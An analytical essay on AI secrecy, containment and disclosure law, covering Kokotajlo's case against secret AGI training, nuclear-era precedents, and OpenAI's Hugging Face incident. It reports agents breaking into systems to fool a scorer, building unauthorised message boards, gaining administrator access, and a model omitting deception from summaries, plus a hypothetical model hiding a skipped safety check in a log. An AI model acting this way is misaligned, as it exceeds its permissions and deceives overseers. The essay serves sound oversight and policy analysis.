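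Researchers have long kept unrepaired weaknesses in other people's systems secret for a while before publishing them. Stronger AI makes this practice more important, but it doesn't make publication impossible. The difficulty is making sure the waiting period ends.

Other kinds of openness should survive because companies gain from them. Companies will want to announce what their systems can do, since customers and investors pay for capability, and a mathematical proof does little for a company's reputation if nobody can read it. Companies that trail the leaders will probably keep publishing methods and weights, so frontier secrets may become public months or years later. Government pressure could restrict some of this openness in one country, but the experience of cryptographers in the 1970s shows how hard that is when people elsewhere can do the same work.

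Openness about safety has good theoretical support and, unlike openness about code, does little to help a rival catch up. But it is hard to sustain when the news is bad. A report that a model deceived its developers can reduce sales and prompt government action, so a company that wants revenue and fears being stopped has reason to withhold it. Google, for instance, said nothing about its model's intrusions until a newspaper asked.

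## What goes wrong when research is done in secret?

A company that hides bad news about its system also shuts out people who could have helped fix the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who objects to secrecy rather than containment, builds on this point in his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo expects developers to keep a first AGI secret for months while they use it to automate their own research. Only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what it could do. That would leave a few dozen people to make the system trustworthy and judge whether they had succeeded.

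A similarly small group, made up of the company's leaders and a few people from the executive branch, would act on their reports. Kokotajlo thinks that even a company with selfish aims would tell the president about the project, because a president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would lack the expertise to evaluate the safety case, and would hesitate to consult many experts because any of them might leak the secret.

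This group would have to settle very hard questions. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a redesign would probably let people read the system's high-level thoughts, but it would take time and money and make the system weaker. In another, the system has behaved well so far and nobody can tell whether it is pretending. People who have already approved a risky project have a motive to conclude that it wasn't very risky, and a deceptive system would encourage them. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AGI that its developers believe is safe. Even if the AGI were aligned, the same few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

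Secrecy might still be worth these dangers if it kept rivals from learning about the research. Kokotajlo doubts that it would, because he expects the Chinese government to find out through spying and hacking.

He used to favour secrecy because he thought openness would set off an intense race, won by whoever cut corners on safety or used AGI most aggressively to seize power. He changed his mind partly because he came to think rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He had also seen openness as a choice between publishing weights and code and saying almost nothing, and had overlooked that a developer could publish a system's abilities and safety case while protecting its weights. Finally, he had assumed that the best protection against bad people with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now expects the situation to be so chaotic that good people would be tempted to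 abuse their power too.

Kokotajlo says he is not confident in all this, and his claim about racing is the easiest part to doubt. In autumn 2026, Anthropic delayed a training run and OpenAI shelved a model, so the leading companies can evidently slow down somewhat, and presumably they can also speed up when they hear that a rival is ahead. His reply about what a company gives up by publishing is better, since a published safety case gives a competitor little help.

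### Who knew about the Manhattan Project

Kokotajlo's main precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He says the project was kept secret from Congress, partly for fear that it would lose its funding, but the Soviet Union found out about it.

Secrecy limited oversight of the Manhattan Project without stopping Soviet espionage. The War Department told a handful of congressional leaders about the project in 1944, and most other members voted for the money without knowing its purpose. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful war spending, agreed in 1943 to leave one of the project's plants alone. He received a full briefing only in April 1945, about two weeks after he became president. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the project's Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945,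 and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied that design.

The Manhattan Project kept its secret from Germany, the enemy its leaders feared most. When German physicists interned in England heard about Hiroshima, some of them at first refused to believe it. The Soviet Union had sympathisers inside the project, but Germany, as far as anyone knows, had none. The precedent suggests that a project can keep its work secret from some rivals, but that its secrecy depends on the loyalty of its staff, which keeping elected representatives ignorant does nothing to improve.

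AI companies have trouble keeping even short secrets. On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information published concerns about how well people could monitor OpenAI's Astra model, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI released the model two days later.

### Oak Ridge

Secrecy can also hide a danger from the people handling it. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, described a wartime example in his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*.

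The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, purified uranium for the bomb, but the army had not told the workers there what the material was for. Senior officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never have that much in one place, so they saw no danger. They had overlooked that water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium far more readily, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction. The reaction would not have exploded like a bomb, but the radiation could have killed people nearby.

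Emilio Segrè, visiting Oak Ridge from Los Alamos, saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution without any precautions against a chain reaction. Feynman went to inspect the plant. On instructions from Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, he told the army that the laboratory could not take responsibility for safety at Oak Ridge unless the people there understood what they were doing. The officer in charge thought about it for a few minutes and let him explain the danger. The plant's engineers then redesigned their procedures.

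Feynman told this story thirty years later and may have embellished it, but the physics is sound. Publishing the research would have exposed the fault, but telling the project's own engineers was enough. The case is therefore mainly evidence against secrecy between parts of the same project. Kokotajlo expects this kind of secrecy to increase at AI companies, because dividing staff into silos is a standard way to improve security.

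### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15.

The designers knew that a neutron hitting the lithium-6 in the fuel would produce tritium, which fuses and releases energy. They treated the other form of lithium, lithium-7, as nearly inert, although it made up about 60% of the lithium. But a sufficiently fast neutron splits lithium-7 into helium and tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. Scientists at Los Alamos had missed this in their measurements. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

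Any well-equipped university laboratory could have studied how fast neutrons affect lithium-7, but outside physicists did not know that a bomb depended on the answer. If they had known about the fuel, one of them might have checked and caught the fault, though nobody can be sure. Keeping the fuel secret also protected less than it seemed to, because the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb containing lithium in August 1953.

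The same community of physicists had earlier answered a more alarming question correctly in secret. In 1942, Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found good reasons why it could not, and later calculations supported his conclusion. Kokotajlo mentions this episode and predicts that an AGI project will have similar arguments, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation".

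The physicists were secretive both times, but they understood the relevant reactions better in the first case. AI is more like the second case, since nobody can yet work out how a frontier model will behave in new situations. Kokotajlo points out that even SpaceX's Starship rocket has exploded repeatedly, although the company can simulate it using well-understood physics. A small group can safely work alone when it can calculate the answer, but if it has to rely on judgement, it needs people who would make different mistakes.

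### A safety institute that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried secrecy for safety reasons. In November 2018, its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would stay internal unless staff specifically decided to release it.

MIRI's staff were trying to clear up basic confusions about how intelligent systems work, and Soares feared that any real insight might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to worry at every step about whether an idea was safe to share. He also preferred to spend time on research rather than on writing for outsiders.

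MIRI reported in December 2020 that it had made limited progress on the main line of work it began in 2017, and that its leaders were looking for something more promising. It has since put most of its effort into policy and public communication. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in 2021 that the institute had discouraged colleagues from even asking one another about their projects, which made it hard for her to evaluate the alarming claims about AI that were supposed to justify the secrecy. Some of her former colleagues disputed other parts of her account.

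MIRI's own staff took about three years to recognise that the research was not working. Outside critics might have seen the problem sooner or found a way to rescue the work. It is hard to say which, because MIRI never published most of it, and this also limits what other researchers can learn from the failure. The secrecy probably did little other harm, though it probably also prevented little if the work produced few important insights.

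### Three investigators at OpenAI

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine its July incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

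OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site at the end of July, but it invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in their data, which made six days in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from agents that had used the main message board. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' plan, was the name of an agent.

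Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack on Hugging Face and found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports had said the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce those answers.

A month earlier, METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares those needs with what the investigators got.

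| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, as the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
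| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was sensible containment, but it stopped anyone from experimenting on the system that most needed explaining.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The investigators did not examine the agents' use of message boards in training since May, or their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. They also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

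The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of it. It made up differences between two sets of transcripts, and its account of one agent's plainly deceptive act left out the deception. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board, but they could not rule that out either, because OpenAI copied the board only after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. An inquiry like this would be much less reliable if the models involved were seriously trying to mislead the investigators.

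OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except the general scope and terms. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators say that OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, but investigators who depend on companies to invite them are in a weaker position than those with a legal right of access.

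Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the company did not reveal this until August. The agents built the main board in Artifactory, a software distribution tool that does not keep its users' activity separate. If OpenAI had disclosed the message boards in May, an outside engineer who knew Artifactory might have warned the company before the attack.

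### The October dismissals

About a month after the report came out, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the incident. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety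 concerns or speaking out".

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, even though communicating with METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation while the investigation was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood at the time.

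Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

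All three deny leaking the concerns about Astra to The Information. Korbak and colleagues say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention rumours about a board-level memo, and say nobody at OpenAI had put this allegation to them.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing more sensitive information, or it may have used its confidentiality rules to get rid of inconvenient employees. A company with dangerous secrets must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them. But when the rules and the evidence are both secret, the remaining staff can't easily tell whether a colleague was dismissed for carelessness or dissent. The three say former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals have weakened internal review, whatever the reason for them.

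The dispute also resembles one of Kokotajlo's examples from the year before. Korbak had been investigating why people found it harder to monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models. He and the other two want companies to stop making changes that make monitoring even harder, which may require developers to give up some capability. Kokotajlo expected a small group to settle this kind of trade-off in private.

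### Whether secret work can get good review

Defenders of secrecy can reply that a project can get enough good criticism from people it trusts. Cleared outsiders, rival teams and inspectors could all provide it.

The US Navy is the best example of secret work done safely. It has run nuclear reactors on ships since the 1950s, and much of the technology is still classified. A powerful central office inspects crews and can stop a ship from operating its reactor. Civilian safety experts with clearances review new designs. The navy has had no known reactor accident that harmed the public. But its inspectors know how a reactor works and what a safe one looks like, and nobody knows that about a frontier AI model.

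Reviewers also need someone to act on what they find. In 1974, after a secret review, Sandia, the laboratory that engineers much of an American nuclear weapon apart from its core, warned the government that some older weapons might not be safe in a fire or a crash. Eric Schlosser describes what followed in his 2013 book *Command and Control*. The military resisted expensive changes, and many of the weapons stayed in service for years. The defence secretary took one type of missile off bombers on alert only in 1990, 16 years after the warning, after the heads of the weapons laboratories had testified in Congress and the Washington Post had reported the danger.

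Rival teams help only if they collect their own evidence. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos, but the new laboratory did not prevent the error at Castle Bravo. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single research team can explore every useful way of testing a model. That is a good reason to have several teams, but rivals have less reason to share their unreleased systems.

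Teams inside a company depend on its management. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that leaders for each area now reported to its head of safety. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether such a change weakens the risk assessments.

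Outsiders with clearance have produced the best results so far. METR's review of internal models at four companies documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. No company could have seen that pattern from its own records alone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends going further by placing outside evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's. They could then see much more without sensitive material leaving the company, which answers the objection that every expert might leak secrets. GovAI wants these assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising the alarm.

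Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. The four participants are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

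Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that nobody in OpenAI's programme can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that even Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations over time. Mowshowitz takes a reasonable middle view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes a programme that nobody forced on OpenAI, but points out that it falls short of Altman's promise.

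Even a generous system of clearances would add only a few dozen people. Kokotajlo thinks openness would bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to the problem, and no system of clearances will provide that. Embedded evaluators can still help counter bias if they can publish what they find, because they did not build the system and do not need it to succeed. OpenAI will redact confidential information from their reports before publication. It also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

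Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. By early December it had said that OpenAI narrowed its access, and Nightingale's researchers warned that it might be unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo had not had that right, the public could have mistaken an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

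## What must developers disclose about systems they have not released?

Outside evaluators mostly work inside AI companies by invitation, on terms the companies set. A government can demand information by law, but most AI rules take effect only when a company puts a product on the market.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this to assumptions that lawmakers took from product safety law. Lawmakers assumed that a company finishes developing a product before deploying it, that the danger comes from customers' use, and that regulation therefore begins at the point of sale. None of these assumptions fits a system that a company keeps for its own staff, who use it to build the next one.

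Regulators also learn about a released system without having to ask, because customers complain, researchers run tests and journalists write about the results. When a system is withheld, regulators can find that they need information about it to show that the law covers it, but only the company can give them that information. Kwon and Casper give the example of a federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would have to know which developer to ask. The penalty would be a ban on deploying the model, which the bill defines as giving access outside the developer's custody, so it would do little to deter a company that never meant to release its system.

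In other dangerous industries, oversight begins before a product is sold. American nuclear inspectors work inside power plants, and drug companies must send regulators their trial plans before testing a drug on people.

### California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, directly addresses internal use. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a report on each new model they deploy. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only staff use needs no public report.

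A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from the developer's control. The office keeps the summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

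Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly, which is the default, but a company can set another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing.

The developer must also publish a framework explaining how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. The public can therefore learn how the developer would assess an unreleased system without learning that it has one.

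A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Under the narrow definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents physically hurt nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the break-in did or did not qualify.

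The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the changes made to earlier drafts of the bill to meet opponents' objections. These removed requirements that developers publicly disclose risk assessments for internal models and, from 2030, undergo independent audits. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove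 by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints and give monthly updates on each one.

The law's protections do not cover what an employee tells journalists or outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. The law may well cover a safety researcher in his position, but these protections do not extend to a disclosure to METR. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections.

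### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a law firm's analysis, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March brought it close to California's SB 53. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter in several ways, though Kwon and Casper call the two laws' provisions on internal use nearly identical. Under New York's act, a company must report incidents within 72 hours and needs the state's agreement to submit its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The state may also pass those summaries to other government bodies, while SB 53 allows this only for incident reports and reports from employees. New York's act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

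New York also requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, even if they never release it. They must give names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not a list of their systems. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a company could presumably avoid it by keeping an unreleased system away from its New York staff and computers.

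EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November. The office that will read the summaries made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It will need more staff to question what the companies send.

Illinois has gone further on checking compliance. Its law also takes effect in January 2027 and requires summaries of internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). From January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must publish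 redacted audit reports. A later bill in the New York State Senate would introduce state-accredited verifiers there too.

These laws may not last. A federal executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks California's and New York's could be prime targets.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is harder to interpret. Its duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, cover models that a company places on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that the Act still covers most internal use. A company can put an AI system "into service" under the Act by supplying it for its own use. Staff who use a model usually build it into such a system by giving it tools and access to the company's computers. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a company that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into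 service should count as having placed the model on the market.

The rest of the recital makes this less certain. It says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, and it also excludes research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market. But it adds that models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company could rely on the exemptions, and the European Commission could rely on the sentence about systemic risk.

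The Act separately exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not cover using AI to speed up commercial model development, though they accept that the Act's boundaries are untested.

Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. Until then, officials mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. The Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. If the Act covers the system, this notice could reveal it well before release.

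| Law | Trigger | Duty for internal systems | Who sees the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, for models at least partly in New York | Risk summaries every three months unless the state agrees otherwise; incidents within 72 hours; registration | Department of Financial Services, which may share it with other agencies | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering |
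| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Being a large frontier developer, for the main duties | Risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours; yearly audits from 2028 | State emergency agency; the public sees redacted audits | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Placing a model on the market, and arguably internal use | Risk assessment throughout the model's life; incidents within 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

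The American fines are tiny for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million.

### Who decides what counts

All these laws leave a lot to the company's judgment. California and New York expect developers to review a model's risks before using it "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. Staff may start by trying a model on small jobs and come to depend on it over several months, without anyone clearly deciding to deploy it.

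Models in internal use also change constantly. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools in February. By March its abilities may be very different, though the company can say that no single change was large enough to report. The next summary may mention this, but regulators receive the company's account without the test results behind it.

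Kwon and Casper set out several options without choosing among them. Regulators could require disclosure based on whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. This would target the risk well but depend on honest reporting. A threshold for the total computing power spent running a system would be easier to verify, but it could cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Regulators could also demand the underlying test results and a log of changes, and block a company's product releases until its internal systems comply.

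### Fifteen questions for developers

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes what a useful report would contain. The report would cover any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The same rules would apply whether or not customers can also use the model, because giving it this work is about as risky either way. The table condenses the paper's 15 questions.

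| Subject | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few tests relevant to AI research; what share of the computing for internal AI use goes to these models; where their abilities exceed those of public models |
| Use | What tasks they do; how long they run without human steering; what share of changes to frontier training a human expert reviews, and how |
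| Safeguards | What protections exist; how the company has tried to defeat them; scores on tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the models |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how it updates its practices; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

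If companies will not answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four facts:

- where the models' abilities exceed those of public ones
- what safeguards are in place
- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and its planned response
- how much of the change to its training process human experts review

The share of training changes that people review is probably the most useful of these for judging whether a model could pass a fault to its successor. Publishing it could also embarrass the developer, and Charnock and colleagues accept that it may have to stay in private reports.

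Each company would write a general version for the public, with sensitive details removed, and a full version for regulators and trusted evaluators such as METR, sent through secure channels. Some facts could reach the public after a short delay. Charnock and colleagues prefer regular reports to an extra section in the document that accompanies a new product, because a company can use a model for years without releasing anything built with it.

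A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. The proposal leaves "significantly" for others to define, but cites a suggestion that companies report whenever a change invalidates their published safety case. If little had changed, a short confirmation would be enough. A company would still have to report any new kind of privileged work, even if it thought the old safety case covered it.

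The rule about significant changes matters more than the 90-day limit. If AI had tripled the speed of research, a company could make nine months of ordinary progress between two regular reports.

### Kokotajlo's list

Kokotajlo would let the public see much more. In the AI Futures Project essay, he suggests that once a company's systems reach a set score on chosen tests, it should publish its best internal results on every capability of interest. It should also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model its staff still use, so they can look for faults and do alignment research. It should publish a safety case, keep it up to date, invite public comment on it, and let employees criticise it on social media without clearing their posts first.

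He would start by asking chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Voluntary commitments and government rules would follow. He is less confident in these policies than in his argument against secrecy.

Publishing scores and a safety case reduces secrecy without weakening containment, since the company can still keep the system offline. Structured access, which lets outsiders use the system under conditions without receiving its files, also reduces secrecy, but it weakens containment because each user is one more person whom the system could persuade or who could try to misuse it. A company could not keep the system offline while letting 10,000 academics use it from their own universities.

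### What each audience would learn

Imagine that in January 2027 a company finishes a system far better at hacking than anything on sale, and decides not to release it. In February, staff start using it to write training code for its successor. In March, they catch it altering a log to hide that it skipped a safety check. The alteration does no damage.

| Rules | Regulators | Outside researchers | The public |
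|---|---|---|---|
| Present law, including the state laws that start in January | A summary of the company's risk assessment, probably by spring; the altered log only if the company thinks it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Nothing, unless the company invites them | The company's general framework; perhaps later an anonymous entry in a yearly report on incidents |
| Fuller reports to regulators, an option in Kwon and Casper | The test results behind the summary and a record of changes to the system | Nothing more | Nothing more |
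| Charnock and colleagues | Full answers when the new use begins in February, then at least every 90 days | Full answers for trusted evaluators; the public report for others | That an internal system is well ahead at hacking, its general uses and its main safeguards |
| Kokotajlo, in the AI Futures Project essay | At least what the public sees | Monitored use of the system itself | Its scores, the safety case, and criticism from staff and outsiders |

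The altered log is the best evidence in this story that the system is misaligned, and the company could easily conceal it. Under present law, the company is the first to judge whether the incident is serious enough to report. Charnock and colleagues think disclosing recent incidents would help, but none of their 15 questions covers them. Under Kokotajlo's plan, an employee could mention the log when criticising the safety case, or outside researchers might catch the system doing something similar.

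### Costs and replies

Rivals could learn from these reports. A company that reported moving much of its computing power to internal use would reveal that its automated research was going well, and competitors might hurry to copy it. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only rough or adjusted figures, and sharing anything that might intensify the race only with regulators and evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. This solves most of the problem, because regulators can use detailed figures without publishing them.

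Attackers are a more serious concern. A precise account of how a company monitors its models would help an intruder or a misaligned model avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues therefore favour publishing the general methods used to shape a model's behaviour but keeping the details of particular safeguards confidential. Trusted outsiders still need those details to find weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

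Disclosure can help defenders too. Delaney and Acharya suggest treating the time between a system's first internal use and its release as an "adaptation buffer". Security firms can use that time better if someone tells them what is coming.

Selective reporting is the hardest problem to fix. A company can answer every question truthfully and still choose the most flattering tests, and outsiders without access cannot check. Charnock and colleagues seem too optimistic in thinking that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could expose them later. A company that feared a government order to stop would have a strong reason to play down bad results, and a $1 million fine would hardly deter it. SB 53 also excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

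A duty to publish bad findings could discourage a company from looking for them. Confidential reviews would make this less likely, but the public would then depend on the regulators. Illinois's audits should help, although an auditor who checks whether a company followed the law may not find out whether its system is safe. Evaluators with direct access, like METR in its review of four companies' internal models, can test more of a company's claims.

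The objection that reporting is burdensome is weaker, at least for the 15 questions. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost, but they expect most of it to come from setting up the first report. Large developers already run many of the tests for their public models and must already prepare confidential summaries for California.

Kokotajlo's plan would cost much more, mainly because of the 10,000 researchers. Somebody would have to vet them and pay for the computing power to monitor how they used a system that might be very good at hacking. A company could start with a few hundred researchers and add more as its monitoring improved. It could publish the scores and the safety case without waiting for any of the researchers.

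## Who should decide when a contained system is released?

An official who gets a worrying report about a withheld system can do little unless somebody has the power to stop its release. The disclosure laws mostly let the company that built a system decide whether to release it. A national government, a single national project, or an international body could decide instead.

| Who decides | What it knows | What it gains by releasing | What it gains by withholding | Who can overrule it | How it could fail |
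|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | The most, from its own tests, logs and staff | Sales, users and investment | Sole use of the system for research | Its board in theory, otherwise the government | Releases early to keep up with rivals |
| A national government | What companies tell it, and the results of its own short tests | Economic growth and exports | Sole use by its army and spies, and no blame for a disaster | Courts and the legislature, if they hear of the decision | Favours friendly companies, or acts on a misunderstanding |
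| A single national project | As much as a company, but with no domestic rival for comparison | Prestige and growth | A lasting advantage over other states and over opponents at home | The head of government and few others | Misses its own errors, or serves the people who run it |
| An international body | What member states let its inspectors see | Benefits that members can share | No blame for an accident | Powerful members, by veto or by leaving | Deadlock, cheating, or a halt that never ends |

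Only the first row describes settled practice. The American government started to act as a decision-maker in 2026, and the last two rows are proposals.

Companies have the best claim to decide if the criterion is knowledge of the system. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it. Few outsiders had the evidence to make either decision as early. But a company that waits loses customers to rivals, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a bad release.

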